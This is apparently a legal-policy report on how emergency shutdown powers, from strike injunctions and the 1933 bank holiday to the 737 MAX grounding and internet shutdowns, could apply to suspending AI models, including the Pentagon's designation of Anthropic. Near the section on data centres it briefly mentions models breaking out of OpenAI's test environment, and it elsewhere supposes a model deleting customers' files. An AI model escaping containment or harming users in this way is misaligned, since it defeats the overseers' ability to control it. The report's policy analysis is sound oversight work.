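In 1947, the US Congress left a term very close to "national interest" out of the Taft-Hartley Act. An airline strike would easily meet a national interest test, and so would trouble with any widely used AI model.

### What carries over to AI

Taft-Hartley's most useful feature for an AI statute is that a judge issues the order. Judges granted the steel injunction a day after the government asked and the ports order within hours, which weakens the usual objection that courts are too slow for an emergency. Because an AI incident might not allow even that much time, a statute could let an official act alone for, say, 72 hours and require a judge's order for anything longer. The government would have to put its evidence into sworn statements at the start, when it is most tempted to make claims without evidence.

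Involving a judge creates the risk of a stay. The courts put the steel injunction on hold during the appeal, so it had no effect for 17 days. A delay that long would have lasted almost as long as the June export controls did. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead keep restrictions in force during reconsideration. A legislature has to choose who bears the risk during those first weeks, and strike law offers no way to avoid that choice.

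A fixed time limit would also work for AI suspensions, with some changes. A Taft-Hartley injunction ends after 80 days unless Congress passes a new law, so it cannot become permanent by default. The worst outcome when it ends is another strike, but a suspended AI model might still have the fault that led to its suspension, and returning it to service automatically could be dangerous. A shorter limit that a court can extend on new evidence would suit AI better than a single long one.

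The duty to keep negotiating is harder to copy for AI suspensions because the government is one of the parties. A strike is a dispute between two private parties, and both have something to lose from delay. A government that has suspended an AI system can refuse every fix the developer offers and lose little, while the developer loses revenue each day. A body like the board of inquiry would help by publishing what the model did and what each side proposes. A neutral arbitrator like the one in the Ontario ruling, with the power to decide whether a fix is good enough, would also help.

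### Orders to continue and orders to stop

Strike law differs from AI suspension mainly in that strike orders keep a service running, whereas a suspension stops one. In the steel case the Supreme Court wrote that Taft-Hartley recognises a public right to have vital production go on "unimpeded for a time". Bush relied on the flow of trade and Hajdu on the delivery of medicines. Each time, the public's need for continuity was the government's best argument. When the government suspends an AI model, that need becomes an argument for the developer, because the order cuts off customers who depend on the model.

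In the steel case, judges did not have to weigh the harm an injunction would cause, because Congress had already decided that keeping the mills open justified it. An AI law that copied this rule would let a court approve a suspension without considering the hospital or software company that loses its service. A judge should instead have to compare the danger from the model with the harm from withdrawing it, and ask whether a rollback would be enough. Rolling back to a safe earlier version can remove the danger while keeping most users supplied, whereas a strike injunction does not have to do both.

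Mistaken orders also harm different people in the two cases. If a judge wrongly halts a strike, employees work for up to 80 days without their main source of bargaining power, but the public still gets steel. Wrongly suspending an AI system harms both its developer and its users.

An order to suspend a hosted AI model is easier to enforce than an order to end a strike. A back-to-work order depends on thousands of people turning up, and Air Canada's flight attendants defied one. A suspension needs only one company, or a few, to comply. That makes it more reliable in a real emergency, but it also removes a practical check on bad orders, because a developer with investors and government contracts is much less likely than a union to defy one.

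Strike law would be a closer guide to the reverse case, in which a developer withdrew a model that hospitals or power companies relied on and the government wanted it restored. Taft-Hartley itself would probably not apply, because it covers strikes and lockouts, not a company's decision to stop serving its customers.

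## Emergency orders that halted banks, trading, aircraft and telephone networks

Some emergency orders stop a private service because the service itself has become dangerous, and these are closer precedents for suspending an AI model than strike law is. The US government closed every bank in the country in 1933 and grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and it can halt trading in a company's shares for ten days. Governments have also cut off telephone and internet networks. (The wartime closure of American gold mines was different, because it aimed to free miners for other work.) Some of these shutdowns ended within days and others lasted more than a year, depending mostly on what had to happen before service could resume.

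### The bank holiday of 1933

By early 1933 thousands of American banks had failed, and depositors were withdrawing cash in case their own bank failed too. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to save a large one in Detroit. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) argues that the closure caused a panic instead of preventing one, because it confirmed fears that the banks were unsafe. Between 8 February and 8 March, the public's holdings of cash grew by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%.

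Treasury and Federal Reserve officials drafted an order to close all the banks, but President Hoover would not issue it. Dighe writes in *Saving Private Capitalism* that Hoover wanted public support from his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, and doubted that the order would survive a legal challenge. By the morning of Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March, every state had closed its banks or restricted payments.

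*Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933), issued at 1 a.m. on 6 March, declared that hoarding and foreign-exchange speculation had created a national emergency. It ordered all banks, including credit unions and the Federal Reserve Banks, to stop paying out deposits, making loans and doing any other business for four days. The Treasury secretary could allow exceptions. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

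Roosevelt's order closing the banks had a weak legal basis. He relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let a president regulate foreign exchange and movements of gold and currency. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, call his authority "dubious" because the country was not at war and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. The original section also covered transfers of credit, except those for transactions wholly within the United States. Roosevelt's proclamation quoted the section only as far as gold and currency, ending in an ellipsis, and identified the act by its date instead of its name. Hoover's attorney general had said that such an order would rest on a "shoe string" and had advised Hoover not to issue one without assurances from congressional leaders that they would ratify it promptly.

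Congress ratified Roosevelt's proclamation on 9 March, three days after he issued it. The House had no copies of the bill, so the Speaker read out a draft, and members passed it after 38 minutes of debate. The Senate passed it that evening. The Emergency Banking Act approved what Roosevelt had done and let presidents use section 5(b) in any national emergency they declared. Congress never ratified Truman's steel seizure. The Supreme Court now reads emergency statutes more strictly, so a president who stretched one to suspend an AI model would need quick ratification even more.

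On 9 March, Roosevelt's *Proclamation 2040* (1933) extended the four-day bank closure "until further proclamation". The next day he issued an executive order setting out how banks could reopen (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Banking Holiday of 1933*, 1933). Members of the Federal Reserve System had to apply to the Treasury for a licence through their regional Reserve Bank, and state authorities could reopen most other banks.

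Officials sorted the banks into three classes, as Jabaily, in *Bank Holiday of 1933*, describes:

- Class A banks were solvent and in little or no danger of failing.
- Class B banks were weak or insolvent, but officials thought they could reopen after a reorganisation.
- Class C banks were insolvent and would stay closed.

Sound banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank reopened on Monday 13 March, and banks elsewhere followed over the next two days. By 15 March, banks with 90% of the country's banking resources were operating again. About 4,000 banks never reopened.

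Historians disagree about why depositors trusted the reopened banks. The review took less than a week, followed no fixed standards and gave rejected banks no appeal. Silber thinks only the naive could have believed in it, and he attributes the recovery to the Federal Reserve's promise of unlimited currency, which in effect insured every deposit in a reopened bank. By the end of March the public had returned two-thirds of its hoarded cash to the banks.

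Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, give more credit to the government's bank supervisors. The supervisors had identified troubled banks during earlier crises but could not close them. Once Roosevelt let them, his assurances about the remaining banks became credible. Dighe adds that even the *Wall Street Journal* did not question the review. These explanations are compatible, since a guarantee costs less if the worst banks stay closed.

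The emergency powers lasted much longer than the bank closure. President Truman did not end the Treasury's licensing of banks until 1947. Eisenhower and Kennedy relied on the 1933 emergency to regulate gold, and a Senate committee found in the 1970s that it was still in force, according to Casey and colleagues. Congress gave the bank holiday a sound legal basis by ratifying it quickly, but set no expiry date for the wider power it granted in those few hours.

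### Ten-day trading suspensions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days. Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC needs only to be of the opinion that the public interest and the protection of investors require the suspension. It does not have to give notice, hold a hearing or make formal findings. The suspension expires automatically, without anyone having to prove that the problem has been resolved.

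In the 1970s the SEC used this short-term power to stop trading for long periods by renewing its orders. It suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of issuing misleading press releases, from November 1973 to January 1975. In April 1975 it suspended trading again because Canadian police were investigating possible manipulation of the shares, and it issued 37 consecutive orders that extended the suspension for a year. Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 shares and had traded heavily in the stock, sued and argued his own case in the Supreme Court.

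The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sloan in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), holding that the SEC could not keep renewing a trading suspension on the same facts, even if it decided every ten days that investors still needed protection. Justice William Rehnquist called the ability to stop trading without notice or a hearing "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact". He noted that wherever the Securities Exchange Act allowed longer measures, such as suspending a security's registration for up to 12 months, it required notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The SEC could still issue a new order if it discovered a separate scheme.

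The SEC said it needed long suspensions because its other remedies were inadequate and the market needed time to learn about the manipulation. Rehnquist replied that the agency had sought a court injunction against the company during the first series of orders, and that it could also publish what it knew when the ten days ended and let investors decide for themselves.

Congress had known about the renewals and had not stopped them, so its silence became an issue, as it had in the steel case. The majority saw no convincing sign that Congress approved. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), but he was less sure that the law forbade every renewal on the same facts, because Congress had known of the practice when it amended the act in 1964.

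The Court also had to decide whether it could hear the case, since the last suspension had ended two years before it ruled. It applied an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". A challenger has to show that the action was too short to litigate while it lasted and that they can reasonably expect to face it again. An AI developer could use this exception after a suspension of a few weeks, and would have a stronger case if the government had threatened another.

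*Sloan* interprets a single statute, so it would not stop an agency from renewing AI suspensions under a law with no time limit. A legislature that wants the same protection should explicitly ban renewals, because the SEC kept renewing suspensions for more than two years in total despite a plain ten-day limit.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, less than six months after one operated by Lion Air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had responded to the Lion Air crash with a measure milder than grounding the planes. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive about faulty sensor readings. These readings could cause a flight-control program called MCAS to force the plane into a dive, Business Jet Traveler reported.

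After the second Boeing 737 Max crash, the FAA at first maintained that the aircraft was safe, while regulators in dozens of countries grounded it. The European Union's regulator, EASA, suspended its flights on 12 March 2019 (*Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019), and the FAA grounded it a day later. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) described President Trump's announcement as a reversal of the FAA's position. Boeing recommended a grounding the same day, though it said it still had full confidence in the aircraft.

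*FAA emergency order grounding 737 MAX planes* reproduces the text of the order, which cites new evidence that had arrived that day. Wreckage showed how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off, and improved satellite data showed its flight path. This evidence suggested similarities with the Lion Air crash. The FAA did not claim to know the cause, but wrote that the similarities warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The statute required only an emergency related to air safety, so the FAA needed physical evidence of a possible common defect but not proof of one.

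The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) relied on a law written for air safety emergencies, so the agency did not have to stretch a wartime statute. It barred American airlines from flying the Boeing 737 MAX 8 and MAX 9 anywhere, and everyone else from flying them in US territory. Older 737s stayed in service. Aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing but could not take off again. An order suspending an AI model could similarly let tasks already under way finish, unless those tasks are themselves dangerous.

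The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date, and the FAA did not rescind it until 18 November 2020, after 20 months of repair and review. Under the FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020), the ban on American-registered aircraft would end only once the agency published an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that lists the corrections an aircraft needs. Each existing aircraft needed those corrections, including new flight-control software, before it could fly. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance. The FAA thus replaced a blanket ban with a permanent rule that any airline could meet for each aircraft separately.

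A ten-day limit works for suspensions of share trading because investors can protect themselves once they know the facts. It would not have worked for the Boeing 737 MAX, because the aircraft would have been just as dangerous on the eleventh day. Passengers can't inspect flight-control software, and the people an AI model might harm may not even use it. A seriously faulty AI model is therefore closer to the MAX than to Canadian Javelin's shares, and an order suspending it needs conditions for restarting as well as a time limit.

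### Cutting off telephone and internet service

In the United States, the president's main statutory power over private networks comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The president may close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, but may close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The power over wire facilities expires six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress or the president sets an earlier date. In both cases the president need only consider the closure necessary for national security or defence. The section sets no technical test for closing or reopening a network. It is unsettled whether a data centre that serves an AI model would count as a wire facility.

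The Department of Homeland Security also has a protocol, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), for shutting down and restoring mobile networks in an emergency. Midpage, a legal research service, describes it as a voluntary process that could, for example, stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. The department has kept most of the text secret, so the public knows little else about when officials would use it.

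The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the document after officials in San Francisco cut mobile service during a peaceful protest in 2011. The department released a heavily redacted copy. It argued that the full text would help someone pose as an official, get around the checks on whether an order was genuine, and endanger lives.

A district judge ruled for EPIC in November 2013. The appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). The appeals court held that the protocol served law enforcement purposes and that the Department of Homeland Security could withhold text if releasing it might endanger lives. The lower court still had to decide whether the department could safely release any parts. The Benton Institute's *Court won't force US to divulge secret strategy*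 reported that the appeals court later refused to rehear the case.

EPIC argued that shutdowns carry safety risks, and cited a warning from the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator. The department's concern about impostors is reasonable, and an AI developer would also need to check that a shutdown order is real. But that concern only justifies keeping passwords, contacts and procedures for confirming an order secret. A government could publish the events that justify a shutdown, the officials who may order one and the conditions for restoring service without helping anyone forge an order.

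India has had far more shutdowns, and its Supreme Court has tried to limit them. On 4 August 2019 the authorities in Jammu and Kashmir began issuing orders that cut off mobile internet and landlines, according to The Legal Quorum's *Case Summary*. They relied on a criminal procedure law for preserving public order and on 2017 rules for suspending telecoms services. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions in court. Even then, the government did not produce all of its orders, so she had to contest some restrictions without seeing the reasons for them.

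Five months later, Justice Ramana (2020) gave the Court's judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) summarises the ruling as allowing even a complete internet shutdown if it was temporary, necessary and proportionate. A proportionate restriction goes no further than its purpose requires. The 2017 rules did not require the government to publish its orders or review them periodically. According to Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, the Court imposed both duties until the government amended the rules. Legal Service India's *Anuradha Bhasin v/s Union of India* reports that a committee had to review each suspension within seven working days of the previous review.

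The Court told the authorities to reconsider their orders but did not restore service itself. A week later, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2020), mobile users in some districts of Jammu could reach only the websites of essential services such as banks, and districts in Kashmir did not have even that access. In May the Supreme Court of India (2020) considered a challenge to an order limiting mobile internet to slow 2G connections. It left the decision to a committee of senior officials, and full-speed mobile service did not return throughout the territory until February 2021.

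The duty to publish has also had limited effect. Maheshwari and Daka (2024), in *Curtains over Connectivity*, counted 428 shutdowns in India between 2020 and 2024 and found that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. A proportionality test is hard to use against an order that nobody outside the government can read. Frequent review also does little if the reviewers are officials of the same government and no outside body ends the shutdown when they fail to act.

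### Time limits, restart conditions and technical standards

The shortest orders either expired by law or gave the government a strong reason to end them. Roosevelt could have kept the banks closed after 9 March, but the whole economy and his recovery plan needed them open. The authorities in Kashmir had much less reason to hurry, since the harm fell mostly on residents. A government that suspends one company's AI model would also have little reason to hurry. Time limits help, but *Sloan* shows a court may have to enforce them.

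An order is easier to reverse when service can return in stages. Officials reopened banks one at a time, and the FAA's directive let each aircraft fly again once it met the conditions. An AI regulator could similarly restore a model to selected customers first, or restore it with one risky capability switched off. But staged restoration can prolong a shutdown, as it did in Kashmir, where the authorities had no fixed standard to meet before restoring full service.

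Technical standards help provide that restart point. The FAA had approved aircraft designs and set conditions for safe flight long before the crashes, so it could turn the investigation's findings into required repairs. A regulator without comparable standards for AI models can order a model offline, but it can't easily tell the developer what a repaired version must do to return. The developer then has to satisfy officials whose demands may change, and a court has no clear way to judge whether those officials are being unreasonable. The regulator may also suspend too much, because it can't reliably separate the dangerous version or capability from the safe ones.

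The government managed the bank holiday without fixed standards, but its bank supervisors had years of examination records, and the Federal Reserve could lend to a weak bank that reopened by mistake. Lending cannot undo the harm if a regulator returns a dangerous AI model to service too early. A cautious regulator would probably keep models offline for longer, which makes it more important for an AI shutdown law to require restart tests to be in place before an emergency. Where the fault is new and no test exists, the law could give the regulator a few days to propose one and let the developer challenge it.

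The table compares the orders, with the three communications powers listed separately because their rules differ so much.

| Order or power | Trigger | Legal basis | Scope | Duration | Conditions for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holiday, 1933 | Mass withdrawals of cash and gold | Trading with the Enemy Act, then ratification by Congress | All US banks | Four days, then extended; reopening began after one week | Licence or official permission, sound banks first |
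| SEC trading suspension | SEC's opinion that investors and the public need protection | Securities Exchange Act, section 12(k) | One security | Ten days, with no renewal on the same facts | None; the order expires |
| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Two crashes with a possible shared cause | Federal aviation law on safety emergencies | MAX 8 and 9, for US airlines and in US territory | 20 months | Repairs, pilot training and maintenance |
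| Communications: section 706 | Proclaimed emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wire | Communications Act of 1934 | Radio stations and wire facilities | No fixed limit for radio; at most six months after the war or threat for wire | None stated |
| Communications: SOP 303 | Critical emergency, such as a bomb threat; detailed criteria secret | Voluntary government protocol | Mobile networks | Not public | Restoration process, mostly secret |
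| Communications: Kashmir, from 2019 | Threat to public order | Criminal procedure law and 2017 telecoms rules | Phone and internet service across the region | Months of near-total closure; slow mobile internet until February 2021 | No fixed test; periodic review by officials after the 2020 ruling |

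## US statutes that might already reach an AI model

To stop a dangerous AI model today, the US government would have to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. So far it has used only export-control law for this. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) considers three other statutes that a president might cite to make developers submit models for testing: the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act. The Pentagon has also used two procurement laws against Anthropic, which stop the government from buying a model but do not take it offline. None of these five laws clearly lets an official order an American company to withdraw a hosted model from American users.

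### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to make industry supply the Korean War effort. Three of its seven original parts survive. Title I lets the president put some orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III funds new production capacity, and Title VII contains miscellaneous powers, including the power to demand information from companies. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president can no longer use the Act to seize a company's property, as Truman could have in 1952.

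The president can invoke the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency, as long as the action is for the "national defense", a term Congress has redefined several times. Mehra (2025) notes in *Executive Orders on AI* that the term now covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. Mehra reads the Act narrowly but still thinks national security could include guarding power grids against cyberattack. Action against a model that helped people attack the grid would probably meet this requirement.

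A power to stop anything is much harder to find in the Act. Title I lets the government give a contract a priority rating, which requires the supplier to fill it before any unrated order. During the pandemic, officials used these ratings to get masks and ventilators made on the government's schedule. They would have to restrict AI indirectly. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, describes two ways to do this. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its licensing conditions, or it could order other developers to prioritize different work over building dangerous models. The survey describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely use of Title I. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

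Both methods would work better for slowing the training of a new model than for withdrawing one already in service. A priority order displaces other customers only if the supplier is short of capacity, so a developer with spare chips could fill the order and keep serving the public. The Act also allows a president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence. Chips might pass that test, but it is hard to call a model scarce when its owner can copy it for almost nothing.

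Under the Act, the government could place a priority order for an older version of a model, but the developer would not have to withdraw the newer one.

The government has tried to apply the Act to AI twice. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results. Mehra argues that this stretched the Act, because the reports had no connection to producing or stockpiling anything. The Institute for Law & AI's survey calls it legally dubious to object, as one version of this argument does, that the Act concerns production and not restriction. But the survey was defending a duty to report, and the objection has more force against an order to stop. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025.

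The second attempt was a threat in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to make it supply its model Claude without its limits on military use. That would have been closer to the Act's original purpose, since he wanted to keep the model in service on the government's terms.

A president would also have to check that the Act was still in force. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. Congress then moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

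On 2 September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap budget law that funds the government until 11 December and extends "a broad range of programs", according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The announcement lists surface transportation and veterans' programmes but not the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a separate bill that would renew the Act for five years. That bill would also limit government control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that defence required it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

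### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

IEEPA has a narrower trigger. The president must find an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad and declare a national emergency over it. Presidents do this often, as President Obama did in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. With AI, the foreign source is the harder requirement to meet. Hackers abroad using an American model would qualify, but a model that began deleting its customers' files because of a flaw in its training would qualify only if officials could trace the flaw to someone in another country.

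The president may then "prevent or prohibit" the use of property, among other things, but only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An American company's contracts with foreign customers involve such an interest, so the president could probably forbid the company to serve those customers. Its contracts with American customers don't involve one, so to reach them the government would have to argue that the company's foreign users or shareholders have an interest in the model itself.

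A president also cannot use IEEPA to restrict the import or export of informational materials, such as books, films and news, whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. An AI developer would argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. The government would reply that a model that breaks into computers is a tool, not a publication. That reply is stronger for a model that acts on its own than for one that only writes text, but most frontier models both write text and act on their own.

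The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* makes broad readings of IEEPA riskier. The government had argued that the power to "regulate . . . importation" included a power to tax imports. The Court held that it did not (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The vote was six to three (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*). SCOTUSblog reported that Chief Justice Roberts suggested courts should be sceptical when a president relies on a claimed emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress.

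A suspension order would fare better than the tariffs did under this kind of reading, because IEEPA expressly lets a president prohibit transactions, so the government would not have to derive that power from the word "regulate". But the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the government would need a court to read that requirement broadly. A court that reads the statute this closely is unlikely to accept that a few foreign shareholders are enough to bring every American's subscription under it.

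An unlawful order can stay in effect while courts review it, as the tariffs did. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but put their rulings on hold, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided. A developer ordered to take its model offline could likewise win in every court and still have to keep it offline until the appeals ended.

### Section 706, data centres and networks

Lawyers also cite section 706 of the Communications Act as section 606, its number in the U.S. Code. Data centres connect to the internet mainly by cable, so a president would need the power over wire facilities, which requires a proclamation of war or threat of war. A president could have issued one without much difficulty in 2026, when the country was fighting Iran.

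It is hard to decide what counts as a wire facility. The Act defines wire communication as sending signals by cable or a similar connection, along with the equipment and services incidental to sending them. That definition easily covers the cables and routers that link a data centre to the internet, but it fits the chips running the model poorly, because they compute an answer instead of carrying a message. The government could claim that the computing is incidental to the transmission, but in an AI service the transmission is incidental to the computing.

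Officials could avoid this question by closing only the connection. But a large data centre serves many customers, and a developer may run the same model in several places, so an order aimed at one model would cut off unrelated services and might still miss a copy. The model could also keep running inside the building. If a model was misbehaving in a company's own tests, like the ones that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July, isolating the building might be what officials wanted.

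The Institute for Law & AI ranks this power among the "somewhat less promising" ones. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject using either IEEPA or the Communications Act to force models through government review. A wartime order to disconnect a data centre would be closer to the Communications Act's text than mandatory review, but it would do much more damage.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

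Two procurement statutes let the defence secretary exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk". Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after concluding in 2010 that the global technology trade had left military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both concern what the government and its contractors buy, and neither gives an official power over a company's sales to the public.

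The Pentagon used both against Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms. In January 2026 Hegseth required every Pentagon AI contract to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave it until 27 February to drop those too. That afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

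In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Her final ruling five months later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), held that they were unlawful retaliation. It also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had gone beyond what section 3252 allows.

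The judge's finding of retaliation rested largely on the government's own documents. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. The memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Its author, the official negotiating the contract, emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close". Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had talked of using the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Anthropic's model was essential.

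The judge also found that Hegseth had ignored the limits in section 3252. The statute concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. It requires the secretary to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives anyone had considered. The risk assessment came from the wrong official. The section also does not let the secretary bar contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work.

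The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it on military systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a later version. Because Anthropic has no access to the installed copies, an order to Anthropic to suspend Claude would not have stopped them.

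Anthropic lost its claim, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to make every agency drop its products. The judge said that exceeding a statute is not in itself a constitutional violation, and that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his own constitutional powers. A developer fighting a suspension would probably do better to argue that the agency broke the statute it relied on, an argument Anthropic made successfully.

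The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

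The wording of the two statutes partly explains the difference. FASCSA covers a supplier that may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation does not require malice. The judges focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a military one.

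The two courts reached different conclusions on free speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's criticism and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. The court excused the lack of notice because the Iran war began within days. The California ruling explains the timing better, since a genuine risk assessment should come before the decision. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials made the same point to the D.C. Circuit in October. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason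 to choose another supplier, which the California judge left the Pentagon free to do.

The FASCSA designation remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the one under section 3252, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour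 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The public could use Claude throughout the dispute, so the designation was not a suspension. But a designation could still put great pressure on a developer. Anthropic gave evidence that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A government with no power to suspend a model could instead threaten a designation and ask the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.

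The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is also in tension with kill-switch proposals. If a supplier's ability to change what a model will do makes it a supply chain risk, the Pentagon might decide that a law requiring developers to keep a working off switch adds to that risk. Congress could prevent this by stating that a shutdown mechanism required by law does not count as a supply chain risk.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

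Ten days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with powerful new models mainly through cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

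Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI.

Trump planned to sign a broader version of the AI executive order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text provides that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model.

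That clause gives developers limited protection. It prevents officials from basing a licensing scheme on this order, but does not forbid them to use other laws. Another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, including export controls. The licensing clause also covers only permission to develop, publish, release or distribute new models, and does not mention suspending a model already in service. The order creates no legal rights, so a developer could not sue to enforce the clause, and a president can revoke the order at any time.

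### How far existing law can stretch

The Institute for Law & AI's survey is more optimistic about existing law than the critics. It calls the Defense Production Act, export controls and IEEPA "particularly promising". But it ranks laws by how useful they would probably be for overseeing AI, deliberately includes some long shots, and does not estimate whether any use of them would survive in court. It also gives a short answer of "no" to the question of whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI.

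Mehra worries most that each time a president stretches the Defense Production Act, the next stretch becomes easier. She thinks presidents had already exceeded their authority under it three times before AI: to keep meat plants open during the pandemic, to plan for future pandemics, and to speed up the supply of baby formula. But all three aimed to secure supplies or prepare for a shortage, so an order to stop a service would go further than any of them.

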